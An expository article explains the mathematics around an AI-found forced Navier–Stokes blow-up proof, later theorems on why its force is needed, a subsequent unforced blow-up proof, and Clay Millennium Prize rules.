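They also use the flow's angular mean. If $\mathcal R_\varphi u$ is the flow after a rotation through the angle $\varphi$ about the axis, the angular mean is the average over all angles,

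$$v=\frac1{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\mathcal R_\varphi u\,d\varphi.$$

An axisymmetric flow equals its average around the axis. In OpenAI's flow, that average is essentially the vortex, because the pulses average to zero.

Theorem 1.1 applies to flows that have finite energy and are smooth before time 0. It has three hypotheses. The first limits how fast the angular mean may grow. It uses a shrinking radius $\ell_r=(-t)^{1/2}$ and a shrinking length $\ell_z=(-t)^{1/2-h}$, where $h$ is some number between 0 and 1/2. For some constant $C$ and up to two derivatives in total ($a+b\le2$),

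$$
\begin{aligned}
|\partial_r^a\partial_z^b v_r| &\le \frac{C}{\ell_r^{\,1+a}\,\ell_z^{\,b}},\\
|\partial_r^a\partial_z^b v_j| &\le \frac{C\,(-t)^{-h}}{\ell_r^{\,1+a}\,\ell_z^{\,b}}\quad\text{for } j=\theta \text{ and } j=z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second hypothesis is that at each time $t$ before 0, the flow is exactly axisymmetric in a ball of some radius $\rho(t)>0$ around the origin. The third is that the force is real analytic in space at every time before 0, and that the force and its first two spatial derivatives stay bounded up to time 0.

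The velocity therefore stays bounded near the origin right up to time 0, so the origin is a regular point and no blow-up happens there.

The growth bounds depend on direction because $\ell_r$ and $\ell_z$ match the radius and length of OpenAI's core. Each derivative across the axis multiplies the bound by $1/\ell_r$, and each derivative along it multiplies the bound by $1/\ell_z$.

Older theorems rule out an axisymmetric blow-up if every component of the velocity stays below a constant times $(-t)^{-1/2}$, which is called a Type I bound. In OpenAI's vortex, the swirl and the axial flow have an extra factor of $(-t)^{-h}$, so the blow-up slightly exceeds that bound and is called Type II.

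OpenAI's construction needs $h$ below 1/100, but the theorem covers every value up to 1/2, so a different choice of $h$ would not help. The theorem also applies no matter how fast the symmetric core shrinks.

### Checking OpenAI's flow

OpenAI puts all the pulses and their corrections in the annulus around the core. The annulus starts where $X=r^2/(2q)$ reaches a fixed value $X_a$. Here $q$ is never less than the time left, $-t$, so $X$ is less than $c^2/2$ within a distance $c\sqrt{-t}$ of the origin. If $c$ is smaller than $\sqrt{2X_a}$, that whole ball lies inside the inner edge of the annulus and contains only the axisymmetric vortex, so $\rho(t)=c\sqrt{-t}$ satisfies the second hypothesis.

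The growth bounds took more work, because OpenAI's paper contains separate estimates for the vortex and for each round of corrections, which Constantin and colleagues had to combine into one bound. Their heaviest use of Claude and ChatGPT, by far, was to decipher OpenAI's paper. Scott Armstrong and Tuomo Kuusi compared the resulting list of properties with OpenAI's Lean code.

They conclude that if the flow blows up as OpenAI states, its force can neither vanish throughout any neighbourhood of the singular point nor be analytic there. They don't claim to have verified OpenAI's proof, but Lean has checked a proof of the blow-up, so the condition matters little in practice.

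They also give a much shorter argument for OpenAI's exact flow. Outside the annulus, the fluid only circles the axis, so $u_z$ is zero throughout an open region. But at the origin, $u_z$ equals a positive constant times $(-t)^{-1/2-h}$. An analytic force would make the velocity analytic, and an analytic function cannot be zero in one open region and positive elsewhere in the same ball. The open region can lie arbitrarily close to the singular point, so the force has to act near that point too.

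This shorter argument doesn't assume that the flow blows up. Theorem 1.1 rules out any redesign of the outer flow meant to get around that argument, such as adding a faint axial current, if the redesign preserves the growth rates and the symmetric core.

### From a symmetric core to a symmetric flow

The proof begins with a theorem Kahane published in 1969. If the force is analytic in space, viscosity makes the velocity analytic in space too, at every moment before the blow-up. Kahane gave the details for forces that are gradients and remarked that the result extends to other forces, and Constantin and colleagues explain why.

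Now fix a time and an angle $\varphi$, and subtract the rotated flow from the original:

$$D(x)=u(x,t)-(\mathcal R_\varphi u)(x,t).$$

Inside the core, $D$ is zero because the flow there is axisymmetric. In the rest of the ball, $D$ is analytic. By the identity theorem, an analytic function that vanishes on a small ball vanishes on the whole connected region around it, so $D$ is zero everywhere in the larger ball. This holds for every angle, so the flow is axisymmetric throughout that ball. The argument applies to each time separately, so the core may shrink at any rate.

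An analytic force is therefore incompatible with OpenAI's pulses, because the pulses depend on the angle. The argument does not rule out a force that is smooth but not analytic, because such a force can act in the annulus without affecting the core at all.

The rest of the proof doesn't use analyticity. It has to show that an axisymmetric flow with these growth rates cannot blow up under any force that stays bounded along with its first two derivatives.

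### An axisymmetric vortex cannot gain enough spin

For the rates in OpenAI's own vortex, one can see the obstacle in the circulation $\Gamma=ru_\theta$, which is the angular momentum of a unit mass of fluid about the axis. In an axisymmetric flow, the pressure is the same all the way round the axis and cannot push fluid around it. The circulation therefore obeys

$$\partial_t\Gamma+u_r\partial_r\Gamma+u_z\partial_z\Gamma=\Big(\partial_r^2-\frac1r\partial_r+\partial_z^2\Big)\Gamma+rf_\theta.$$

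At a point where $\Gamma$ is largest, its first derivatives are zero and its second derivatives are not positive, so only the force can raise it. A bounded force acting for a finite time can raise it only by a finite amount. (The proof also needs a bound at the edge of the region, which follows from an established theorem that singularities of these equations are rare.)

The circulation in OpenAI's vortex grows slowly but without limit, like $(-t)^{-h}$. A fully axisymmetric flow under a bounded force could not produce this growth. OpenAI's pulses make it possible by carrying angular momentum from one radius to another.

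The theorem covers more than this case, because its growth bounds are only upper limits. Bounded circulation alone does not rule out blowup through the flow's motion towards and along the axis. The rest of the proof deals with that possibility.

### Zooming in on the supposed singularity

The growth bounds imply that the three rates of stretching and squeezing, $|\partial_ru_r|$, $|u_r/r|$ and $|\partial_zu_z|$, are at most a constant divided by $-t$. Constantin and colleagues prove that in an axisymmetric flow they must be much smaller than that near the singular time:

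$$(-t)\Big(|\partial_ru_r|+\Big|\frac{u_r}{r}\Big|+|\partial_zu_z|\Big)\to0.$$

In OpenAI's flow, by contrast, $(-t)\,\partial_zu_z$ at the origin is exactly 4 at all times close to the blow-up. This is possible only because the pulses make the flow asymmetric outside the core.

To prove the limit, suppose it fails. Then there are times $t_n$ approaching 0, and points at those times, where the expression stays above some fixed positive number. Around each such point, take a box of radius $(-t_n)^{1/2}$ and length $(-t_n)^{1/2-h}$, and magnify it to a standard size. Measure time as $s=t/(-t_n)$, so that $t_n$ always corresponds to $s=-1$. As $n$ increases, the rescaled flow starts at earlier and earlier values of $s$, and the limit is a flow with an infinite past, called an ancient flow.

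The proof follows the potential vorticity,

$$\Omega=\frac{\partial_zu_r-\partial_ru_z}{r},$$

which measures the rolling motion in planes through the axis. In the magnified variables $R$ and $Z$, with $V$, $W$ and $S$ for the rescaled radial, axial and swirling velocities, it satisfies

$$\partial_s\Omega+V\partial_R\Omega+W\partial_Z\Omega=\Big(\partial_R^2+\frac3R\partial_R\Big)\Omega+\delta_n^2\,\partial_Z^2\Omega+\partial_Z\Big(\frac{S^2}{R^2}\Big)+G_n.$$

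Here $\delta_n=(-t_n)^h$ is the ratio of the box's radius to its length, and $G_n$ comes from the force. The table gives the size of each term for $h=0.005$, leaving out constants.

| Term | Factor | $-t_n=10^{-6}$ | $-t_n=10^{-200}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radial diffusion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Axial diffusion | $(-t_n)^{2h}$ | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Swirl, away from the axis | at most $(-t_n)^{2h}$ | 0.87 | 0.01 |
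| Force | $(-t_n)^{5/2+h}$ | $9\times10^{-16}$ | $10^{-501}$ |

The swirl term disappears because the circulation is bounded and the elongated box shrinks the term by a further factor $\delta_n$. The force disappears much faster than the other terms, whatever its shape, as long as it and its derivatives stay bounded, so it cannot directly drive the collapse at these scales. Near the singular point in OpenAI's flow, the force is needed only to start the pulses, which break the symmetry.

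The limit obeys

$$\partial_s\Omega+V\partial_R\Omega+W\partial_Z\Omega=\Big(\partial_R^2+\frac3R\partial_R\Big)\Omega,\qquad |\Omega|\le C|s|^{-3/2-h}.$$

Transport moves values of $\Omega$ around and diffusion averages them, so neither can increase the largest value. The bound makes $\Omega$ arbitrarily small far enough in the past; at $s=-10{,}000$, for example, it is below a millionth of $C$. Since the largest value cannot grow later, $\Omega$ must be zero at all times.

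A short calculation then removes the remaining motion. In the elongated box, $\Omega=0$ means that the axial velocity $W$ doesn't depend on $R$. Incompressibility gives

$$\partial_R(RV)=-R\,W'(Z),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=-\tfrac12R\,W'(Z).$$

The growth bounds keep $V$ bounded for all $R$, so $W'$ must be zero, and then $V$ is zero too. All three rates of stretching and squeezing therefore vanish in the limit. But the points were chosen to keep these rates away from zero, and this contradiction proves the claim. If the chosen points move ever further from the axis relative to the size of the box, a similar argument works in a flat plane.

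### Why radial diffusion was the new difficulty

Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol developed the zooming method for a companion paper, *Regularity for axisymmetric Navier-Stokes with an Euler length* (2026). They magnify the flow at a length scale large enough for viscosity to vanish in the limit, which leaves the Euler equations. Without viscosity or a source from the swirl, each bit of fluid keeps its potential vorticity as it moves. Tracing the fluid back into the distant past, where the bound is tiny, shows that its potential vorticity was always zero.

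This doesn't work for OpenAI's vortex, because its radius shrinks like $\sqrt{-t}$, which is also the distance over which viscosity spreads motion in the time left. Radial diffusion therefore stays equally strong however far one zooms in. Fluid at different radii continually exchanges vorticity, so no bit of fluid keeps its original vorticity.

Constantin and colleagues therefore compare largest values instead of following each bit of fluid through time. The limit might be rough, and diffusion smooths it only in the radial direction, so they first blur the function slightly and show that this causes a negligible error. They then compare the result with a barrier that grows steadily at large distances.

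### From small stretching to bounded speed

The last step controls the enstrophy, the integral of the squared vorticity,

$$Y(t)=\int\chi^2|\omega|^2\,dx,$$

where $\chi$ is a smooth cutoff that restricts it to a ball around the origin. Stretching of the fluid can intensify vorticity, and viscosity reduces it. Let $G$ be the largest rate of stretching and squeezing (including $|\partial_zu_r|$, which the growth bounds already control) and let $W_\theta$ be the largest swirl speed. Constantin and colleagues obtain

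$$\frac{dY}{dt}\le C_*(G+W_\theta^2+1)(Y+1)$$

with a fixed constant $C_*$.

The zoom established that for any small $\eta>0$, $G$ is below $\eta/(-t)$ once $t$ is close enough to 0. This in turn limits the swirl to a constant times $(-t)^{-\eta}$. Integrating the inequality gives

$$Y(t)+1\le C_\eta\,(-t)^{-C_*\eta}.$$

Choosing $\eta=1/(16C_*)$ makes the exponent $-1/16$. If we knew only that $G$ was below $4/(-t)$, the exponent would be $-4C_*$, and the bound would be far too weak to be useful. This is why the stretching had to be small compared with $1/(-t)$.

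The enstrophy also bounds the $L^6$ norm of the velocity, the sixth root of the integral of $|u|^6$, by a constant times $(-t)^{-1/32}$. The fourth power of this bound is a constant times $(-t)^{-1/8}$, which has a finite integral up to time 0. By the classical Ladyzhenskaya–Prodi–Serrin criterion, the velocity stays bounded, so the supposed singular point is regular.

### Comparison with the press summary

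Howlett reported that OpenAI's method "can never be extended to solve the full problem", barring some completely new idea. The theorem excludes the most direct extension, which would set the force to zero near the singularity while keeping the growth rates and the exactly symmetric core. However, an extension could also change the growth rates or the core.

If an unforced flow had an exactly symmetric core, the whole surrounding ball would also be symmetric, because zero is an analytic force, and the ball could not contain pulses. In any unforced flow that does have pulses, traces of them must therefore reach into the core. These traces could be exponentially small, but the core would not be exactly symmetric, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

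Constantin and colleagues can relax the assumption that the core is symmetric, requiring only that the asymmetric part of the flow and its first three derivatives stay bounded, but OpenAI's pulses violate even that condition. They say they don't know how to treat a core whose asymmetry only shrinks like a power of the time left before blowup.

One could look for an unforced flow very close to OpenAI's. The force near the singular point fades faster than any power of the time left before the blow-up, and mathematicians can sometimes eliminate such a tiny error by adjusting the flow. This adjustment might not work here, because the vortex amplifies small disturbances, which is how the pulses grow. Constantin and colleagues mention a simplified fluid model by Stan Palasek in which the force also fades to nothing at the blow-up. Palasek notes, without giving a proof, that the force cannot be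 dropped in the version that corresponds to three dimensions. His remark makes it look difficult to remove the force by adjusting OpenAI's flow, but it isn't a theorem about the real equations.

Unforced axisymmetric flows with other growth rates also remain outside the theorem. In *A logarithmic regularity criterion for the axisymmetric Navier-Stokes equations*, Palasek (2026) wrote in October that the general question "remains completely open". The circulation of such a flow is bounded, but ordinary magnification doesn't shrink it, so the swirl survives in the limit. Constantin and colleagues get their extra factor $\delta_n$ from the elongated box. In general, the best criteria known require the circulation to fall off near the axis like $(\log(1/r))^{-k}$, and Palasek lowered the required $k$ from 3/2 to 5/4.

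Howlett also wrote that the method needs a force "unlike anything that could occur in the real world". OpenAI's force is contrived, but the theorem shows only that it isn't analytic, and analyticity is a poor test of realism. The force from an idealised propeller that pushes on the fluid only in a bounded region isn't analytic in space either. But a force proportional to $e^{-|x|^2}$ is analytic in space, even if someone switches it on and off smoothly.

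No measurement could distinguish an analytic force from one that is merely smooth, because blurring any smooth, localised force over a distance much smaller than an atom makes it analytic. If OpenAI's force were blurred this way, the flow could not blow up at OpenAI's rates with an exactly symmetric core, but the theorem doesn't exclude a blow-up with a slightly asymmetric core.

Silvestre's comment that the theorem essentially separates the forced problem from the one specialists wanted to solve also needs qualification. The theorem prevents one example from settling both problems, but it doesn't show that they have different answers. Any unforced blow-up must lack either the growth rates or the exactly symmetric core of OpenAI's construction.

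### Symmetric forces don't work either

Constantin and colleagues asked whether symmetry could replace analyticity as the condition on the force. Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026) answered yes in October in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows*. They keep the growth bounds, the symmetric core and the bound on the force and its first two derivatives, but replace analyticity with the condition that the curl of the force be unchanged by rotation about the axis. The force may then be zero in some regions and nonzero in others, which an analytic force cannot be.

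Their proof again subtracts the rotated flow from the original. The two forces have the same curl, so their difference is a gradient and the pressure can absorb it. The difference $d$ between the velocities then satisfies an equation with no force,

$$\partial_td-\Delta d+(u\cdot\nabla)d+(d\cdot\nabla)\mathcal R_\varphi u=-\nabla q,\qquad \nabla\cdot d=0,$$

where $q$ combines the pressures and the absorbed gradient. A theorem that Fabre proved in 1996 states that if a solution of such an equation vanishes in a small ball during some interval of time, it vanishes in the whole surrounding region during that interval. This property, called unique continuation, does the work that the identity theorem did before.

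The core could, however, change size so erratically that no fixed ball fits inside it throughout any time interval. For each whole number $m$, Ingimarson and colleagues therefore consider the set of times at which $d$ vanishes in the ball of radius $1/m$. These sets are closed and together contain every time. By the Baire category theorem, at least one contains an entire interval, and unique continuation applies there. Every stretch of time, however short, contains such an interval, so by continuity $d$ vanishes at all times. The flow is axisymmetric, and the rest of the September proof applies unchanged.

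The new theorem includes the old one, because an exactly symmetric core and an analytic force together make the curl of the force symmetric. It also describes OpenAI's force more concretely. Near the singular point, the force must push the fluid differently at different angles around the axis, in a way that pressure cannot cancel.

Ingimarson and colleagues also weaken the original condition. The force needs to be analytic only in a shell that starts inside the core and extends beyond it, and it can be only smooth further in. The blow-up would therefore still be ruled out if the non-analytic part of the force were confined to the innermost part of the core.

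### A theorem that seems to exclude OpenAI's flow

Zhang (2026), in *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations*, goes further and allows any bounded force, with no condition on symmetry or analyticity. However, the paper assumes that the velocity follows a specific pattern near the singularity, with smooth profiles multiplied by powers of OpenAI's variable $q$. Zhang proves that no blow-up with this pattern exists and notes that the pattern closely resembles OpenAI's.

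If OpenAI's flow met all of Zhang's conditions, the two theorems would contradict each other. Zhang thinks it might meet them but hasn't finished checking, and doesn't claim a counterexample. Lean has checked a proof of OpenAI's theorem, so the flow must fail at least one condition unless Zhang's proof contains an error. Bouzekri points out that it must likewise fail a condition of every other theorem that guarantees smooth flow under forces like OpenAI's. One of Bouzekri's criteria rules out a blow-up if $|u|^2/(\nu|\omega|)$ stays below about 0.77 wherever the vorticity is large, and OpenAI's flow doesn't meet that condition.

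The pulses appear to violate one of Zhang's conditions. Write the swirl as $q^{-1/2-h}(E+E_2)$, where $E$ is axisymmetric and $E_2$ contains the part that depends on the angle. Zhang requires $\frac1r\partial_\theta E_2$ to stay bounded. The pulses have a speed of about $(-t)^{-1/2-h/2}$, so their share of $E_2$ is about $(-t)^{h/2}$. Since they average to zero around the axis, their variation with the angle is at least about as large. Dividing by a radius of about $(-t)^{1/2}$ gives

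$$\frac1r\,\partial_\theta E_2\gtrsim(-t)^{-1/2+h/2},$$

which grows without bound. With $h=0.005$ and a millionth of a time unit left, it is already about 970.

Zhang uses this condition and incompressibility to show that the radial speed cannot exceed roughly $(-t)^{-1/2}$. The speed can exceed this bound in a pulse, because fluid moving outwards at one angle makes room for fluid from neighbouring angles.

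In April 2026, five months before OpenAI's announcement, Zhang posted a theorem about flows that are axisymmetric everywhere. Such a flow stays smooth if it has finite energy and bounded initial circulation, and if its inward speed never exceeds a constant divided by the square root of the time left. Zhang adds that essentially the same proof works with a smooth force that acts in a bounded region. OpenAI's vortex has inflow of just this strength, so there was already good reason to think that it could not blow up without something asymmetric.

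## Has the unforced problem been solved since?

Yes. On 20 November 2026, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force. This is the result most specialists had wanted.

The newsletter Understanding AI called the proof stronger than OpenAI's result. That is right for flows in the same setting, because an unforced blow-up also answers the forced problem. The newsletter added that the proof would have been huge news if Alpöge hadn't announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

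### Which official statements it settles

OpenAI had already proved statements C and D, so only A and B were still open in November. *Instantaneous Type I blow-up and non-uniqueness of smooth solutions* (2025) had noted a year earlier that an unforced blow-up would give the prize question a negative answer.

A blow-up makes A false if the fluid fills all of space, and B false if the flow is periodic. Tao, who announced the result on his blog the same day, describes it only as blow-up for the unforced equations in three dimensions, without giving the domain or the conditions on the initial velocity. A blow-up contradicts A as stated only if the initial velocity decays faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. Blow-up in a tiny region is presumably possible in both settings, but each needs its own proof.

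Hindustan Times describes a fluid that "starts out calm". If calm means still or nearly still, that can't be right, because an unforced blow-up has to start from a fairly strong flow.

### The Euler equations came first

The previous step was the unforced Euler blow-up, which OpenAI's agents found in early September. By October, *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* was citing their proof section by section. In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) gave a proof written for people to read in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*. Tao notes that they had heavy AI assistance and that the proof has been formalized in Lean.

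Their fluid is periodic and starts from a smooth velocity. Its speed stays bounded, but its vorticity becomes infinite at one point, the origin. Neighbouring bits of fluid there move in such different directions that the velocity changes infinitely steeply between them.

The proof uses the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In the forced versions, the force creates each new layer just before the previous layer amplifies it, and also absorbs the errors left by the approximations (Laín-Sanclemente 2026, *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*). Without a force, the initial velocity has to do both.

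Alpöge and colleagues start with a steady flow in which neighbouring streams slide past each other. They add a fine wave with velocity

$$w(x,t)=a(t)\,F\big(k(t)\cdot x\big),\qquad a\cdot k=0,$$

where $a$ gives its strength and direction, $k$ its frequency and orientation, and $F$ its shape. If the background velocity near the origin is $Dx$, for a matrix $D$, the sum of background and wave solves the Euler equations exactly when

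$$k'=-D^{T}k,\qquad a'=-Da+\frac{2\,k\cdot Da}{|k|^2}\,k.$$

The background thus turns and strengthens the wave at the same time. The gain is at least a fixed multiple of $e^{1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of two shearing rates in the background. The exponential is about 22,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about $10^{43}$ for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Once the wave is strong and has turned far enough, its own shear amplifies the next wave, with a smaller $\varepsilon$, and infinitely many of these steps fit into a finite time.

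The errors are harder to deal with. One can cancel an error by adding a small correction to the flow, but the flow may amplify the correction too. Alpöge and colleagues avoid this through their choice of the correction's initial velocity. They choose it so that, to first order, every particle ends the time interval exactly where it would have ended without the correction. The displacement $\xi$ of the particles then satisfies

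$$\xi''+H\xi+\nabla q=f,\qquad \xi(0)=\xi(T)=0,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the pressure, $q$ is the change in pressure and $f$ is here the error to cancel, not an external force.

A weight on a spring shows why this works. The equation $\xi''+\xi=0$ with $\xi(0)=0$ has the solutions $c\sin t$, which first return to zero at $t=\pi$, so on an interval of length at most 1, only the zero solution vanishes at both ends. Similarly, if $H$ never exceeds 1 and $T\le1$, exactly one correction meets both conditions, and its size is bounded.

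But each new wave changes the pressure, and a sine wave would soon push $H$ above 1. The waves therefore rise steeply through the origin over a short distance, then fall gently over a long one. This shape keeps the steepness at the origin, which drives the next wave, and makes the harmful part of the pressure small. Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing*, removes the force from the porous-medium result with a similar choice of initial data, putting a tiny seed of every layer into the fluid's density at time zero.

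One can't simply add viscosity to the Euler flow. A viscous flow stays smooth as long as its speed is bounded, and the speed in this flow is bounded. The scales in such constructions are also very unfavourable. In an example that Laín-Sanclemente gives for a buoyant fluid without viscosity, layer $m$ has speed $e^{-e^m}$ and frequency $e^{e^m}$. Its width is then about $e^{-e^m}$, and with viscosity 1 the ratio of transport to viscosity would be

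$$e^{-e^m}\cdot e^{-e^m}=e^{-2e^m}.$$

For the third layer this is about $4\times10^{-18}$, so friction would destroy the layer long before it could amplify anything.

### A collapse that repeats itself

For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster used a different strategy. According to Tao, they numerically built an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, then used rigorous perturbation theory to turn it into an exact one. He calls this approach one of the expected paths to the result.

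A self-similar collapse keeps one shape and only gets smaller and faster, like the simple swirl with speed $\tau^{-1/2}$ and width $\tau^{1/2}$, where $\tau$ is the time left. In a discretely self-similar collapse, the shape may change, as long as it keeps returning at a smaller size:

$$u(x,t)=\tau^{-1/2}\,W(y,s),\qquad y=\frac{x}{\tau^{1/2}},\qquad s=-\log\tau,\qquad W(y,s+S)=W(y,s).$$

Suppose each cycle halves the width. The speed then doubles, each cycle takes a quarter as long as the one before, and the energy in the collapsing region halves. After ten cycles the speed is 1,024 times what it was. The infinitely many cycles together last only $1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\cdots=\frac43$ times as long as the first. Speed times width stays the same, so viscosity is as important in the thousandth cycle as in the first.

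Putting this form into the unforced equations with viscosity 1 gives

$$\partial_sW+\tfrac12W+\tfrac12(y\cdot\nabla)W+(W\cdot\nabla)W-\Delta W+\nabla P=0.$$

The left side must be exactly zero, since there is no force to take up a remainder.

The new variables also make the problem suitable for a computer. A simulation of the original flow would need ever finer detail as the blow-up approached. In $y$ and $s$, the blow-up time is infinitely far away and nothing becomes infinite, so a computer can search for an ordinary motion that repeats with period $S$.

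The exact repeating flow would not qualify for the prize, because its energy is infinite. The reason is a theorem of Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák, who proved that an unforced flow with finite energy cannot blow up while $\int|u|^3\,dx$ stays bounded. For a repeating flow,

$$\int|u|^3\,dx=\int|W|^3\,dy\le\max|W|\int|W|^2\,dy.$$

If $W$ is bounded and has finite energy, the right side stays bounded through every cycle, and the theorem rules out the blow-up. A finite-energy flow can therefore follow the repeating pattern only approximately. One has to change the pattern far from the singular point and prove that the flow still collapses at that point.

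### From an approximate solution to an exact one

Calculating the square root of 2 is a small example of how a numerical approximation can prove that an exact solution exists. Take 1.4 as the approximation. Its square is 1.96, so the error is 0.04. Newton's method suggests replacing $x$ by

$$N(x)=x-\frac{x^2-2}{2.8}.$$

If $N(x)=x$, then $x^2=2$. Writing $x=1.4+d$ gives

$$N(1.4+d)=1.4+\frac{0.04-d^2}{2.8}.$$

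If $d$ is at most 0.015 in size, the last fraction is between 0.0142 and 0.0143. So $N$ maps the interval from 1.385 to 1.415 into itself, and since $N$ is continuous, it leaves some point in the interval unchanged. This proves that 2 has a square root there without calculating it exactly.

For an equation like the one for $W$, the unknown is a function, which the computer stores as a long list of coefficients. Instead of dividing by 2.8, one approximately inverts a linear operator, and one must also bound every rounding error and every omitted coefficient. Mathematicians call this a Newton–Kantorovich argument. It is a standard form of perturbation theory, but Tao doesn't specify which form Alpöge and Buckmaster used.

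*Finite-time blow-up for the real-valued defocusing energy-supercritical NLW* (2026) uses it for a nonlinear wave equation in six, seven and nine space dimensions. The proof starts from numerical approximations to discretely self-similar waves and shows that exact ones exist close to them. Those waves depend only on time and the distance from the centre, so the calculation is much smaller than for a fluid with no symmetry. The physicist Matthew Choptuik first observed this kind of repeating collapse in a field that contracts under its own gravity.

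### What Alpöge and Buckmaster released

Buckmaster hosts the paper and its Lean formalization in the public repository *tristanbuckmaster/navier-stokes*. Tao wrote on 20 November that the paper was technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but that it would need more work to become a professionally written proof. He says the pair "generated" it with heavy AI use, whereas they and Coiculescu had "written" the Euler proof. He doesn't say which steps came from people and which from a model.

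The authors published before the final edit because they feared other researchers would overtake them, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*.

They also held back the numerical data for a key step. On 22 November, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that the repository lacked this data, which the paper promised to supply later, and on 25 November the repository still described this numerical certificate as unreleased. Without it, readers can follow the reasoning but can't repeat the calculation. In the square-root example, this is like publishing the argument about $N$ without the number 1.4 and the bounds on the error.

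By 25 November, nobody outside the team had reported checking that the theorem written in Lean is the intended one. By contrast, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof and its theorem statement on 21 November, one day after the proof's release.

### How this flow avoids the September theorem

Constantin and colleagues proved that a flow cannot blow up if it obeys certain growth bounds, its core is exactly axisymmetric and the external force is analytic. A force of zero is analytic, so the November flow must either break the growth bounds or have a core that is not exactly axisymmetric.

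It almost certainly lacks the exactly symmetric core, because such a core would make an unforced flow axisymmetric in the whole region around the singular point. In a discretely self-similar collapse, the speed never exceeds a constant times $\tau^{-1/2}$, and older theorems rule out an axisymmetric blow-up that slow. This argument assumes only that the exact flow grows at the same rate as the repeating pattern it follows.

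The growth bounds probably fail as well. They suit OpenAI's vortex, which becomes ever more slender, so they limit the rate at which the averaged radial velocity varies along the axis to a constant times $\tau^{-1+h}$, with $h>0$. A pattern that returns to the same proportions in each cycle doesn't become more slender, and its rate is normally about $\tau^{-1}$. This exceeds the bound by a factor of about $\tau^{-h}$, which grows without limit as $\tau\to0$.

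The November proof doesn't seem to draw on OpenAI's vortex. Tao mentions neither the elongation nor the pulses in his outline. Mathematicians were also searching for self-similar blow-up before the September proof. Laín-Sanclemente describes self-similar blow-up and layer cascades as the two main ways to construct a singularity, listing Buckmaster and Javier Gómez-Serrano among the many people who have worked on self-similar blow-up, and OpenAI only among those who have worked on cascades.

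### What remains of the September judgement

Most of what Scientific American reported about OpenAI's proof still holds, but its reports on the open problem are out of date.

| Judgement in September | Position since 20 November |
|---|---|
| OpenAI solved the prize problem as written (Scientific American) | Still true |
| OpenAI's flow needs its force near the singular point (Constantin and colleagues) | Still true if the growth rates and exactly symmetric core stay the same |
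| It is unclear whether anyone can extend OpenAI's proof to unforced flows (Scientific American) | Still unclear, since the November proof uses another method |
| The most important problem is unsolved (Silvestre) | Out of date |

The approach that worked in the November proof was one specialists already had in mind, so the unforced problem didn't need a completely new idea. Readers could easily have concluded from Howlett's warning that it did, but he was warning that OpenAI's method would need one to do without the force, which the November proof doesn't contradict.

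The equations can break down with or without an external force, so the old assumption that the force made no difference to the answer was correct. The force did matter to the proof, because proving breakdown without it required a different flow, and OpenAI's example gave no way to find one.

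## Does the proof qualify for the million dollars?

OpenAI's proof appears to meet the mathematical conditions for the prize, but it doesn't qualify yet. A refereed journal would normally have to publish it, and then at least two years would have to pass. The external force is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is much less clear who could receive the prize for a proof that an AI system found, or whether the later unforced proof might win instead.

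### From publication to a prize

The current rules are in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute's board adopted on 26 September 2018. The institute states on its web page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* that it offers no guidance beyond this document.

Section 4 sets four conditions, and a solution must meet all of them:

1. A "Qualifying Outlet" has published it.
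2. At least two years have passed since that publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept it.
4. It satisfactorily answers the questions in the official problem description.

The institute alone judges the last two.

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication with a worldwide reputation. It needs a named editorial board, an editor who can find suitable referees, a published refereeing process and a place in the MathSciNet database. OpenAI released its proof itself, so the two-year wait did not start on 8 September. Even if a journal had published the proof in December 2026, the institute could not have considered it before December 2028. The proof is 166 pages long and experts find it hard to read, so refereeing will probably push that date back.

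Under section 6(f), the institute may relax or drop its conditions on where a solution is published if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Whether this exception could apply to a paper that exists only online is open to interpretation. Under earlier rules, the institute awarded Grigori Perelman the prize in 2010 for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he had posted online and never sent to a journal.

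The two-year waiting period starts when a solution is published, and mathematicians can accept the solution during that time. *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, an AFP report in the Hindustan Times, incorrectly dates the period from mathematicians' acceptance.

The institute may consider publications by independent researchers, conferences and awards as evidence that a proof has been accepted. Within three months, independent researchers had produced a 280-page exposition of OpenAI's proof and several theorems about its force. But researchers don't yet have as much confidence in it as in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to a BBC report that UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided whether to award $1 million* summarises. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, which covers the same report more fully, attributes the lower confidence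 partly to complaints that OpenAI had relied on earlier work more than it admitted. Those complaints are about credit and don't affect whether the theorem is true.

Lean has settled that, but the Lean code doesn't follow the written proof at every step, so referees will still have to check the paper. It is also unclear how much the code would count in the evaluation. Under Section 6(d), the institute will not consider supplementary material from a solution's author. The clause is probably meant for letters and addenda, and it dates from 2018, when few people expected a solution to come with a computer-checked version.

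Once two years have passed and the solution is generally accepted, the institute decides whether it merits detailed consideration. If it does, a special committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field, examines the solution and reports to the institute, which makes the final decision.

### The clause about counterexamples

In September, specialists objected that OpenAI's breakdown depended on the force and that the problem would remain open without it. The prize rules cover almost exactly this situation. If a counterexample shows that the original problem "survives after reformulation or elimination of some special case", the institute may pay its author a small award from other funds and keep the million dollars for a full solution.

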